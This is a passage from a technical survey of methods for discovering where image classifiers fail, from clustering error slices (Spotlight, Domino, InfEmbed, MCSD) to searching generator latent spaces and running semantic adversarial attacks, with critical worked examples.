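Without the minimum total weight *S*, the ball would shrink onto the single worst image. The team chose 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because smaller groups showed no common theme and larger ones were too broad. To find another group, the program reduces the loss of the images it has already covered and searches again. A ball that covers scattered mistakes also covers the correct answers between them, which somewhat protects Spotlight against returning the set of all mistakes.

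They tested it on a classifier that predicts the perceived gender of faces. Five successive spotlights highlighted faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black people in poor light, and Asian people. Demographic labels that the program had not used confirmed the skew in age and race. On the same photos, GEORGE's worst clusters each had a single gender label but a mix of camera angles, lighting and obstructions.

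Comparing the spotlights with a plain list of the highest-loss inputs is more informative. For a sentiment classifier trained only on English sentences, the first spotlight found Amazon reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently labelled negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint that "one star is too high" recorded with four or five stars. Averaging over a neighbourhood reduces the influence of such isolated label errors. But on chest X-rays, the two themes the team recognised, a letter "R" at the edge of the image and very high contrast, were about as easy to spot in the plain list. The team couldn't interpret the other groups and noted that they lacked the radiological expertise to do so.

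*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, a method that looks for rules instead of regions. Barlow takes features from a separate network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because people find the individual features of such networks easier to interpret. For the images of one class, it selects the 20 features most informative about whether the target model is wrong. It then fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about those features, to predict the mistakes. Each end point of the tree is a group of images, and Barlow ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their share of the class's errors.

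For purses, the rule used a single question, whether a feature that responds to buckles was weak. The target model misclassified 41.8% of the purses on which it was weak, compared with about 21% of the others and 30.9% of all purses. The weak group contained 64% of the purse errors, so its score was 0.418 × 0.64 = 0.27. Barlow can also group images by the model's answer, which exposes false positives. Of the images that the model classified as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, 20.9% showed something else. The rate was 31.8% among those on which a feature for dog collars was weak.

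Singla and colleagues counted a group of images as a failure if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the class's and it contained over a fifth of the class's errors. Trees with one question produced such a group in 60% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and trees with up to three levels did so in 90%. The researchers fitted and scored the trees on the same images, so chance may account for part of the increase. Contrary to usual practice, they used the target model's training images, because only the training set had about 1,300 images per class.

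A precise rule can still be hard to describe. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined the trees for two classes. All of them could describe the features for at least one class, but four struggled with the other. One of the difficult features responded to both sky and wires.

### Adding errors to the coordinates

An ordinary clustering algorithm can take a model's errors into account if its input coordinates include information about them. PlaneSpot (Plumb et al.) uses scvis to reduce the model's embeddings of one class to two dimensions, on the theory that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight *w*, as a third coordinate. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and chooses the number of clusters with a criterion that penalises extra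 ones.

It ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors. Distant cows would score 0.5 × 85 = 42.5, and cows on sand 0.4 × 40 = 16. But the set of all mistakes would score 1 × 85 = 85, so the ranking doesn't exclude it. Barlow's ranking doesn't either, because it puts the groups of one class in the same order. The shape of the clouds protects against such a group, but less so as *w* grows. With a very large *w*, the program sorts photos almost entirely by confidence and produces something close to a list of mistakes.

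*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) defines a group as coherent if its mistakes have the same cause, and its method, InfEmbed, looks for that cause in the training data. The *influence* of a training example on a test example is the estimated change in the test example's loss from retraining the model without that training example. Two test examples belong together if the same training examples influence them in similar ways. Each test example's list of influences would be as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses it into an embedding of about 100 numbers, then clusters the embeddings with k-means.

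The connection with errors is easiest to see for a model's last layer, where the similarity of two examples is

(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′) × (*x* · *x*′)

Here *x* is the embedding, *y* is the correct answer written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and *p* is the list of predicted probabilities. Suppose the classes are "cow" and "not cow", and the model gives a cow a probability of only 0.2. Then *y* − *p* = (0.8, −0.8). For another missed cow with a probability of 0.3, it is (0.7, −0.7), so the first factor for the two cows is 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12. The factor for the first cow and a cow that the model recognises with a probability of 0.95 is only 0.08. For the first cow and a horse that the model takes for a cow with a probability of 0.7, it is −1.12. Photos that look equally alike therefore end up together if the model makes the same mistake on them and apart if it makes opposite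 ones, without anyone having to choose a weight such as *w*.

InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most increased the loss on a group. In one ImageNet group, most of the images showed vine snakes or analogue clocks, two seemingly unrelated classes. The harmful training images listed for this group all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In the training data for a bone-age classifier, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every X-ray from one age group. Among test images without these marks, the worst group InfEmbed found came from that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training images had the added mark.

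On news articles, InfEmbed's groups together nearly matched the set of all the classifier's mistakes. The classifier made 475 errors on 7,600 articles. InfEmbed returned nine groups totalling 452 articles, on which the classifier's accuracy was 3%, so they contained about 438 of the 475 errors. One group was 45 business articles that the classifier had labelled "world", perhaps because they named countries. That is a good hypothesis, but, as with the cows on sand, testing it would require measuring accuracy on all the business articles that name countries.

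### Domino

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, lets the user decide how much errors should count, and it can also suggest a name for each group. It embeds the images with CLIP or a similar model, so it needs only the target model's predictions and no access to its internals. If the embedding is long, a standard technique first reduces it to 128 numbers. Domino then fits a mixture in which each slice *S*ⱼ has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. It chooses the slices to maximise

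Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S*ⱼ) · P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) · P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ · P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ

For photo *i*, *z*ᵢ is the embedding, *y*ᵢ the correct label and *ŷ*ᵢ the target model's prediction. P(*S*ⱼ) is the share of the data in slice *j*. The other factors measure how typical the photo's embedding, label and prediction are of that slice. The fitting program alternates between estimating how likely each photo is to belong to each slice and updating the slices to fit those estimates.

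The exponent γ controls the trade between coherence and error. Take a cow that the target model called a horse, and two slices that fit it equally well in size, embedding and label. In the first slice the prediction "horse" has a probability of 0.8, and in the second it has a probability of 0.1. Everything else cancels, so the probability that the photo belongs to the first slice is

0.8^γ / (0.8^γ + 0.1^γ)

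At γ = 0 this is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, since the prediction has no effect. At γ = 1 it is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments, which makes the first slice about a billion (8¹⁰) times as likely as the second.

The embedding can have an equally large effect, because it has 128 coordinates and small differences add up across them. Suppose the photo sits exactly at the centre of the second slice, and the centre of the first is 0.57 standard deviations away in each coordinate. If both slices have the same spread, the embedding makes the second slice about a billion times more likely, which cancels the effect of the prediction. With γ at 1, the embedding alone would usually determine the slice. When Eyuboglu and colleagues added the loss to the embedding as one more coordinate, ordinary clustering often missed the error slices, probably because the other coordinates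 outweighed the loss. They advise users to lower γ if the groups make no sense and to raise it if the target model does well on them.

Domino fits 25 slices, some of which contain mostly correct predictions. It ranks them by the difference between the mix of predictions and the mix of labels, summed over all classes. The distant cows are labelled 100% "cow" but predicted 50% "cow", so the score is 0.5 for "cow" plus 0.5 for the other classes, or 1. A slice with equal numbers of cows mistaken for horses and horses mistaken for cows would score 0, even though every prediction in it is wrong. Domino makes such slices unlikely by starting each one from photos with a single combination of label and prediction.

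To name a slice, Domino embeds thousands of candidate phrases in the same space as the images. It averages the embeddings of the photos in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the difference. The subtraction removes what photos of that class have in common. Suppose the class is cow, one coordinate measures "cow" and another "beach", and the averages are (0.9, 0.6) for the slice and (0.9, 0.1) for all cows. Without the subtraction, Domino would return "cow", since 0.9 is greater than 0.6. With it, the difference is (0, 0.5), so Domino returns "beach".

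The phrases for ImageNet were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, and for X-rays they came from radiologists' reports. In tests on everyday images where the team knew the slice's name, Domino ranked that name or a synonym first for 35% of rare slices, 41% of those due to a spurious correlation and 39% of those due to wrong labels. Given the number of candidates, that is impressive, but the first phrase was still wrong more often than right. And a correct name describes how the slice differs from its class, which need not be why the model fails. Distant cows are more common on sand, so Domino might well call a slice of them "beach". (Other methods, such as CB-SLICE, start from the words instead.)

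The choice of embedding affected Domino's results, but training the embedding on text did not always help. With classifiers trained in the usual way on everyday images, CLIP did no better than BiT, an embedding trained on images without text. Both beat the target model's own embedding by nearly 15 points in the share of a group's top ten images that belonged to the planted slice. The difference was much smaller for spurious correlations, where the target model has to detect the misleading attribute to rely on it. For those slices, a baseline that sorted images by correct label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture. If a correlation is strong enough, nearly all the mistakes of one type already share the attribute.

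### Measuring coherence without predefined slices

These tests count how many of a group's images belong to a slice that the researchers already know. They can't give credit for a coherent group that nobody had labelled. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, by Yu, Zou and colleagues, offers a measure that needs no such labels. A program links each image to its *k* nearest neighbours in an embedding. The manifold compactness of a group *S* is

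MC(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *q*ᵢⱼ, summed over all *i* and *j* in *S*

where *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of image *i*, and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to the same group. If *k* is 10 and each of 50 photos has eight of its neighbours in the group, the compactness is 8. The whole dataset always scores *k*, the maximum, so comparisons make sense only between groups of the same size, and Yu and colleagues fix the size when they compare methods.

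The measure follows chains of neighbours, so a group can be long and curved and still count as compact. Variance, the usual measure of spread, penalises such shapes. On face photos divided by hair colour and sex, variance sometimes rose even though the group had become more specific.

Their search method, MCSD, optimises loss and compactness together. It gives each image a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

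maximise Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ subject to Σ *w*ᵢ ≤ α*n*

where *n* is the number of images, α is the largest share of them that the group may contain, and λ sets the importance of compactness. Unlike Domino and PlaneSpot, it needs only a loss for each input, so it also works for tasks such as locating pedestrians in a street scene.

MCSD outperformed Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot on 886 cases with planted slices. When the cause was a spurious correlation, 47.4% of the ten images MCSD ranked highest came from the planted slice, compared with 36.2% for Domino, which came second in all three categories. The figures were 61.1% and 52.5% for rare slices, and 60.6% and 51.7% for wrong labels. MCSD also produced the most compact groups, but this is weaker evidence because compactness is part of what it maximises. The planted slices also partly support compactness as a measure, because ranking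 the four methods by compactness gave the same order as ranking them by planted images, except that Spotlight and Domino swapped places for spurious correlations.

Yu and colleagues then applied MCSD to models without planted slices. The table gives accuracy, except for pedestrians and traffic lights, where it gives average precision, a detection score that also accounts for false alarms.

| Data and class | All inputs | MCSD's group | What the sampled inputs shared |
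|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, blond | 76.4% | 33.8% | men |
| Faces, not blond | 98.2% | 75.7% | women in vintage-style photos |
| Chest X-rays, ill | 45.5% | 31.5% | frontal view |
| Chest X-rays, healthy | 91.0% | 63.3% | view from the left side |
| Street scenes, pedestrians | 71.4% | 53.8% | night |
| Street scenes, traffic lights | 69.2% | 57.3% | night |
| Online comments, toxic | 61.2% | 25.2% | favourable views of minorities |

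Most of these descriptions are plausible, and the group of blond men fits a known correlation in that dataset between blond hair and being female. But the descriptions rest on small samples. For the comments, the team asked ChatGPT how ten comments from the group differed from ten other toxic ones, then checked its answer against the group. The model might also do much better than 31.5% on frontal X-rays of ill patients in general, because MCSD prefers images with high loss. MCSD also did not always find the worst group. For blond faces, Spotlight found one with 26.3% accuracy, though it was less compact (5.71 against 8.09).

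Compactness also depends on the embedding, so a group of images of distant cows may score poorly if CLIP gives near and distant cows similar embeddings.

### Failures that no grouping can reveal

A method that groups existing data can't find a failure that the data don't contain. If none of the 1,000 photos shows a cow in snow, no point in any embedding represents one, so no group can reveal whether the model fails on such photos. Wang and colleagues call this a major limitation of InfEmbed, but it applies equally to the other methods.

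These methods also cannot separate attributes that always occur together. Suppose every distant cow stood on sand and every near cow on grass. "Distant" and "on sand" would then pick out the same photos, so the group's size, error rate, compactness and average embedding would be identical under either description. Domino would still return a phrase, but which one would depend on how CLIP embeds the words.

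A few exceptions are not enough to show that sand is harmless. If five of the photos showed a near cow on sand, a model that fails on 45% of such photos would still get all five right about one time in twenty. To find out, the engineer needs many more pictures of near cows on sand, and if the collection has no more, someone has to take or generate them.

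## Attributes as directions inside an image generator

An image generator can produce pictures that a photo collection lacks, such as cows on sand close to the camera. It can also help an engineer who doesn't yet suspect that sand or distance matters, because a program can change the generator's latent code without a specified attribute to vary and record how the target model's output changes.

Li and Xu build on a finding from photo editing. In the latent space of a good generator, a flat boundary, or *hyperplane*, can separate the codes of pictures that have an attribute from the codes of pictures that don't. Suppose a cow generator takes only two numbers, so its latent space is a plane, and a vertical line separates cows on grass (left) from cows on sand (right). The shortest way across the line is at a right angle to it, along its *normal*. Equal steps rightward along the normal produce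 a series of pictures in which grass turns to sand. Steps parallel to the line keep the ground the same but change something else, such as how far away the cow is.

Photo editors use labelled pictures to find the line. Li and Xu have no labels for the attribute they are looking for, so they choose the line by its effect on the target model.

### Searching for the direction with the largest effect

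A hyperplane consists of every code *z* for which *w* · *z* + *o* = 0, where *w* is the normal and *o* fixes its position. The program starts with a random hyperplane and improves it over 1,000 rounds of four steps each.

1. Pick a random code and move it to the nearest point on the hyperplane.
2. Take evenly spaced steps from there in both directions along *w*, and draw a picture at each stop (six pictures for faces).
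3. Run the target model on the pictures and measure how much its prediction changes from each one to the next.
4. Adjust *w* and *o* to increase that change.

The *total variation loss* turns the third step into a number to minimise:

L_V = −log [ 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ |P(t̂ | Iᵢ₊₁) − P(t̂ | Iᵢ)| ]

Here I₁ to I_N are the pictures and P(t̂ | I) is the model's prediction. If four pictures receive cow probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.65, the changes between successive pictures are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, which average 0.10 and give a loss of 2.3. A direction along which the probability only alternates between 0.95 and 0.94 has an average change of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6, so minimizing the loss favors the first direction. The program adjusts *w* by backpropagating the loss through both the target model and the generator, so it needs access to the internals of both, though it alters neither.

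With this loss alone, the search has a trivial answer. A classifier of perceived gender changes its output most when the face changes from a man's to a woman's, and that is no fault. Li and Xu therefore add an *orthogonality penalty*:

L⊥ = *w* · *w*ₜ + Σ *w* · *w*ₖ

where *w*ₜ is the normal for the target attribute, the one the classifier predicts, and each *w*ₖ is the normal for an attribute the user already knows about. The program minimises L_V + λL⊥, with λ at 10 or 100 in the tests that use the penalty. (Read literally, the formula rewards a *w* that points the opposite way from *w*ₜ, which shows the same change in reverse. The reported directions are close to perpendicular, so the program presumably penalises the size of each product.) Li and Xu fit these normals from labelled pictures, so the method needs labels for everything it has to avoid, but none for what it finds.

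At the end, a person looks at several series of pictures and names what changes.

### How close the directions came

Li and Xu first tested the method on SmallNORB, a set of photos of toys, and dSprites, a set of simple shapes. They planted a bias in each classifier by training it on data in which a second attribute matched the target attribute 90% of the time. They report 480 settings, each combining a target attribute, a planted attribute and one of five generators. (The four attributes in one dataset and five in the other allow only 160 combinations, so the total probably counts each of the three methods they compared.)

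They then computed the absolute cosine between the direction they found and the planted attribute's direction, which they had fitted from labels. It is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The table compares their results with those of the Hessian Penalty, a method that separates directions by their effect on the picture. The last column gives the average absolute cosine for a random direction, which in *d* dimensions is about √(2/(π*d*)), and slightly more when *d* is small.

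| Test | Dimensions | Li and Xu | Hessian Penalty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 10 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| dSprites | 10 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Faces, CelebA classifier | 512 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| Faces, FFHQ classifier | 512 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

On the toys and shapes, the method came no closer to the planted attribute than a random direction would. It did better on Li and Xu's main score, which subtracts the alignment with the target attribute from the alignment with the planted one. On SmallNORB it scored 0.12, compared with −0.02 for the Hessian Penalty. But without the orthogonality penalty, Li and Xu's method also scored −0.02, and its alignment with the planted attribute was slightly higher, at 0.25. The orthogonality penalty therefore kept the search away from the target attribute without bringing it closer to the planted one.

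The objective itself may favor directions that mix several attributes. Suppose a cow model's score falls by 0.6 for each unit of sandiness and by 0.8 for each unit of distance. One step in the direction (0.6, 0.8) lowers the score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0, more than a step along either attribute alone. A search for the largest effect will therefore return a mixture of everything the model relies on. The SmallNORB results fit this explanation, since the planted attribute changed the prediction by 0.06 per step and the directions Li and Xu found changed it by 0.13. They think these directions also changed the target attribute.

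The cosine may also be too strict a test, because different directions can apparently produce the same visible change. In one randomly chosen dSprites setting, the alignment was only 0.05, yet the pictures changed from a heart to an ellipse, and shape was the planted attribute.

For faces, Li and Xu trained two gender classifiers, one on each of the public collections CelebA and FFHQ. They planted no bias, so they had no true answer to compare with. As a stand-in, they used whichever of four attributes (age, smile, glasses and pose) changed the predictions most. Each figure in the table averages two generators, and Li and Xu list the four alignments separately as 0.07, 0.05, 0.28 and 0.06. A random direction in 512 dimensions reaches 0.05 about one time in four and 0.07 about one time in nine, so three of the alignments are weak evidence. The alignment of 0.28 is far beyond chance, but it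 still means an angle of 74 degrees between the discovered direction and the stand-in. However, all four discovered directions changed the predictions more than the stand-in did, so a low alignment could mean that the search had found something outside the four attributes.

### What people saw in the pictures

When Li and Xu used a penalty to steer the program away from all four listed attributes, it found directions that changed the lighting, and others that made men balder or changed the length of women's hair. The lighting direction also affected beards, so it did not isolate one attribute. In a study with ten people, the most common answer for one of the four face settings was age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude.

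They also tested standard classifiers of objects and scenes, using generators that each draw a single category, such as cats. The search therefore can't change the class, so it needs neither the penalty nor any labels. It found the shade of cats' fur, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, the layout of conference rooms, and the number of beds in bedrooms, an attribute few engineers would have thought to list. Most of the ten people named these attributes, whereas their answers for the Hessian Penalty were scattered or "cannot tell".

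In eight examples from these categories, the classifier's probability fell by between 0.18 and 0.84. A fall from 0.91 to 0.73 leaves the answer unchanged, since no other class can then exceed 0.27. Li and Xu reply that such a change still matters when a program ranks pictures by probability, as in image search. That is reasonable, but showing an error slice would require measuring accuracy on real photos of cats with each shade of fur.

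### Changing the answer while keeping the class

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, search for errors more directly, and they also automate the naming. Their method, UMO, works in *StyleSpace*, a set of several thousand numbers inside the widely used StyleGAN generators, many of which control a single visible detail. It looks for one edit Δ*s* that makes the target model change its answer on many pictures, by minimising

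α L_target + β L_CLIP + γ L_SSIM + ‖Δ*s*‖₁

The first term is small when the edit reverses the target model's prediction, and the second is small when CLIP still assigns the edited picture to its original class. The third is small when the picture keeps its layout. The last is small when the edit is small, which favours edits that change few numbers. The CLIP term serves the same purpose as Li and Xu's orthogonality penalty. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the edit for a gender classifier changed the person's apparent gender.

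To name an edit, UMO subtracts the CLIP embedding of each original picture from that of its edited version. It compares the difference with the embeddings of phrases from a list written by GPT-4, after subtracting the embedding of a plain phrase such as "an image of a face" from each. Little except the edit should remain in the picture difference, because UMO compares each picture with its own edited version, whereas Domino subtracts the average for a whole class.

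The main test used three classifiers with planted biases. For one, Wang and colleagues trained a gender classifier on 10,000 smiling men, 10,000 unsmiling women and only 100 exceptions for each gender. UMO ranked "smiling" first. It also ranked "lipstick" first for a glasses classifier biased in the same way. For an age classifier biased on bangs, it ranked "brown hair" first and "bangs" second. The team found that 86% of the brown-haired faces in the data were labelled "young" and concluded that UMO had found a second, real bias. That is plausible, but the 86% is little evidence without the share of young faces among the other hair colours. The planted attributes match the labels in about 99% of the training images, so this test is much easier than Li and Xu's.

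UMO's results for an ordinary cat-or-dog classifier are harder to interpret. The top six phrases from a list of 88, including vertical pupils and pointed ears, were the same with StyleGAN as with a diffusion model, which produces pictures by gradually removing noise. But a classifier ought to use vertical pupils to recognise cats, so sensitivity to them is hardly a weakness. Even if CLIP still classifies an edited animal as a dog, its eyes may no longer look like a dog's.

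CLIP may also hide weaknesses that it shares with the target model. If adding a smile made both models classify a face as female, the CLIP term would penalize the edit that reveals the problem.

### Training the generator for the classifier

An ordinary generator may not reproduce the details a classifier depends on. Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, found an extreme case with retinal photos. Their classifier detected a diabetic eye disease, but a standard StyleGAN produced only healthy-looking eyes, so moving through its latent space could not reveal signs of the disease.

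The StylEx method trains a new generator for each classifier. An encoder turns a real picture into a code, and the generator redraws the picture from that code and the classifier's output. Training penalises differences between the original and redrawn pictures, and between the classifier's outputs on the two. The generator therefore has to reproduce any detail that affects the classifier's output, however small.

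StylEx then raises and lowers each StyleSpace number separately in many pictures and selects the one with the largest average effect on the classifier's score for a chosen class. It sets aside the pictures on which that change had a large effect and searches the rest for the next number, so the second number affects the score on pictures where the first had little effect.

Lang and colleagues measured how often they could reverse the classifier's answer by changing at most ten of these numbers in a picture.

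| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

The special training made a very large difference for leaves and retinas, where the signs are small, but almost none for faces. People also recognised the attributes easily. After seeing examples of two changes, they matched a new example to the right change 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Every participant used the word "glasses" to describe the age classifier's top attribute.

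But the top attributes for leaves and retinas were known signs of disease, which a good classifier should use. StylEx has no term that keeps the true class fixed, and Lang and colleagues present it as a way to explain classifiers, with finding biases as one use. Someone looking for weaknesses has to decide which attributes the classifier should ignore. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) adds that a person must label each attribute, which can require expertise, and that StylEx finds only a limited range of attributes.

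### Measuring accuracy along a direction

*Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation* measures the target model's errors instead of changes in its output. Its generator takes ten extra latent numbers and is trained to make each one recoverable from the picture, so that each has a visible effect. The generator also receives the class, so every picture comes with a correct label. The researchers divided each number's range into ten bins and compared the model's accuracy in the best and worst bins. They then looked for a measurable property of real photos that seemed to match the number, and calculated the same accuracy gap on those photos.

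| Factor | Gap on generated pictures | Gap on real photos |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, size | 22.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Traffic signs, lighting | 18.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Faces, lighting | 8.8 points | 6.1 points |
| Faces, skin colour | 7.2 points | 5.3 points |

For traffic signs, the gap on generated pictures was about seven times the gap on real ones for size and about nine times for lighting. This may be partly because the researchers sampled extreme values as often as typical ones. But the classifier got 98.5% of real signs right and only 89% of generated signs, even in the best size bin. Some of the errors must therefore come from the generator making pictures that are unrealistic or don't show the intended sign.

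Fixing the weakness on generated pictures didn't always help on real ones. When the researchers retrained the sign classifier on extra pictures with varied lighting, the gap on generated pictures fell from 18.5 to 2.8 points, but the gap on real photos rose from 2.1 to 3.3.

Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, rank StyleSpace numbers by how steeply each one lowers the score of the correct class. They tested this on handwritten digits, after blurring half of them and adding noise to the same half. Of the ten most harmful numbers, three added noise, three distorted the digit's shape, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. They don't mention blur among these effects, although they had blurred the images. The distorted shapes are more interesting because standard tests that apply filters to images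 can't produce them.

They also looked for *corner cases*, the smallest changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one. Starting from an average digit, they changed one number until the probability of the correct class fell to 0.50. But a "3" bent far enough may look like an "8" to a person too, in which case the classifier has made no mistake. Having people check the pictures, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did for faces, would separate these cases from real errors.

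### Diffusion models

Most recent methods use diffusion models. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that a gradient search directly in an autoencoder's latent space produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes, and that adding a diffusion model on that space made the changes more meaningful.

*Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) needs only the target model's outputs, so it works on models whose internals are secret. The method makes many small changes to one picture's code, records how the target model responds, and trains a small network to predict the response. The network's slope gives a direction, which the method then applies to other pictures. For age and smile classifiers, one direction reversed the answer on 96% to 97.5% of faces. On chest X-rays the share ranged from 75% to 91%, depending on the finding.

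Yet that direction did not correspond to a single attribute. For age, it changed the skin and mouth of one woman but the upper lip of two men, and different starting pictures led to visibly different directions. The method also does not require the true class to stay the same. An age classifier should change its answer when a face looks older, so a high reversal rate is not a sign of a fault.

*DiffEx* (2025) learns several distinct directions in a latent space that includes the classifier's prediction. When it moved men's faces towards "female", lipstick appeared, and when it moved women's faces towards "male", their hair became shorter. Li and Xu's search also found hair length, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that shorter hair raised the error rate for women in their matched faces. This agreement is better evidence of a real weakness than any of these latent-space searches alone.

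Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, start from the embedding of an existing model such as CLIP. Without labels, they find the directions along which the embeddings vary most, then use a diffusion model to draw the edited embeddings. If a classifier's score is approximately *w* · *z*, they reverse it by moving along a direction *v* by the amount

−2(*w* · *z*) / (*w* · *v*)

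With a score of 1 and *w* · *v* = 0.5, the move is 4 units long. With *w* · *v* = 0.01, it is 200 units. Almost any direction can therefore reverse the answer if the move is long enough, so the length of the move is more informative about the classifier than the reversal is. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits left the range in which the generator works well.

Their method draws about 12 faces a second, while SCE, an older method that searches separately for each picture, takes about 50 seconds per face. To exclude adversarial noise, they counted an edit only if it also fooled a second classifier trained from scratch to imitate the first. On a hair-colour classifier built on CLIP, 49% of their edits passed this test, compared with at most 11.5% for the three older methods they could run on it. On an ordinary neural network, SCE did much better than their method, with 92% of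 its edits passing compared with 42%.

Even with a faster method, it is still ambiguous which directions are attributes. Bender and Morik also ran tests on pictures of a small square, using an embedding from a model trained to predict the square's brightness, its horizontal and vertical position, and the brightness of the background. Even with this help, their method without labels cleanly separated only the two kinds of brightness and mixed the two positions. They point out that two diagonal axes describe position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical one. This is the same problem as with sandiness and distance.

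A generator's training data also limits what a search can find, as Li and Xu acknowledge. Large text-to-image models cover far more subjects than a generator of faces or cats, but *RAIGen* (2026) describes minority attributes that these models have learned yet systematically underrepresent in their images. A search that starts from random codes will seldom begin near one. UMO combines two types of generator to reduce the bias of each, but if both were trained on the same photos and none shows a cow in snow, neither generator is likely to produce one.

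## Attacks that generate altered inputs

A *generative attack* searches the settings of an image generator's controls for ones that produce a realistic picture the target model gets wrong. The controls may be a few numbers that set attributes such as age and hair colour, or the words of a prompt. An attack can change each picture differently, whereas the latent-space methods mostly looked for directions that affect all pictures.

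A pixel attack computes an adversarial perturbation that can change every pixel, but only slightly. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour photo, it can adjust 150,528 values. The original label stays correct, but the change does not correspond to an attribute that people can name. A generative attack has far fewer values to adjust and changes the image visibly. Its changes are easier to name, but they can also make the original label wrong.

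Each successful attack shows a single failure. To get from many failures to an attribute, the engineer has to find out what the successful changes share and then test that change on new pictures. A change that is common among the errors may be just as common among the pictures the model still gets right. Suppose an attack on 100 cow photos causes 40 errors, and the ground turned to sand in 30 of those 40 photos. If the ground also turned to sand in 45 of the 60 photos that the model got right, the share is 75% in both groups, so sand doesn't explain the errors.

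### Attributes chosen in advance

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a classifier of perceived gender that got 99.7% of its test faces right. Most of their attacks used Fader Networks, generators that redraw a photo with chosen attributes turned up or down. The program adjusts the attribute values to minimise

max(0, score of the correct class − highest score of any other class)

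If a woman's photo scores 3.0 for "female" and 1.0 for "male", the loss is 2.0. The program backpropagates it through the classifier and the generator to find which attribute values to change, and stops when the answer flips. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero before the attack began.)

The table shows the classifier's accuracy on 500 attacked photos. For comparison, the last column gives its accuracy when the program tried ten random settings per photo and kept the worst.

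| Attributes the attack could change | Attack | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Glasses, age, nose shape (three generators in a row) | 18% | 56% |
| Five attributes (AttGAN, another generator) | 70% | 33% |
| Six attributes (AttGAN) | 39% | 40% |

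Attacks with more controls were usually stronger. Joshi and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the inputs of two classes form round clouds centred on θ and −θ, each with spread σ, and the classifier looks only at the sign of *w* · *x*. The attack can move an input along *k* attribute directions but can't change any pixel by more than ε. They proved that the error rate under attack is at most

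exp(−(*m* − *kc*ε)² / 2σ²)

as long as *m* is at least *kc*ε. Here *m* = *w* · θ is the classifier's average safety margin, and *c* reflects how strongly the attribute directions can influence its score. Each attribute can use up at most *c*ε of the margin. With *m* = 4, *c*ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the bound is 1.1% for two attributes and 61% for six. In the corresponding bound for pixel attacks, the number of pixels takes the place of the number of attributes.

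The bound limits what an attack could achieve, but a search may not reach it. The chain of three generators did slightly worse than nose shape alone. With five AttGAN attributes, ten random settings did far more damage than the gradient search.

An attack that changes only one attribute is weaker, but it shows which attribute caused the failure. If changing only the glasses flips the model's answer, the glasses are the cause. The attack that reduced accuracy to 1% changed age, chubbiness and skin together, so its successes don't show which of them mattered.

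### Reading a ranking off the attacks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, combine many attacks into a ranking of attributes. Their generator, an AttGAN, takes a face photo *x* and a list *a* of 15 preset attributes, each between 0 and 1. The program increases the target model's loss *L* by repeating the update

*a* ← clip(*a* + η · sign(∂*L*/∂*a*))

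The program updates the pixels of *x* in the same way, and the generator redraws the face from both. The program clips each attribute to between 0 and 1 and each input pixel to within a small distance of its original value (1.5/255 in the main test). If the target model predicts one of the 15 attributes, the program lets that attribute move only slightly. An attribute's sensitivity score is the distance it moved between the first and last steps, averaged over all photos.

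On 10,000 faces, a classifier of perceived gender was most sensitive to lipstick and beards. Two models that locate points on the face were most sensitive to moustaches and glasses, which cover some of those points.

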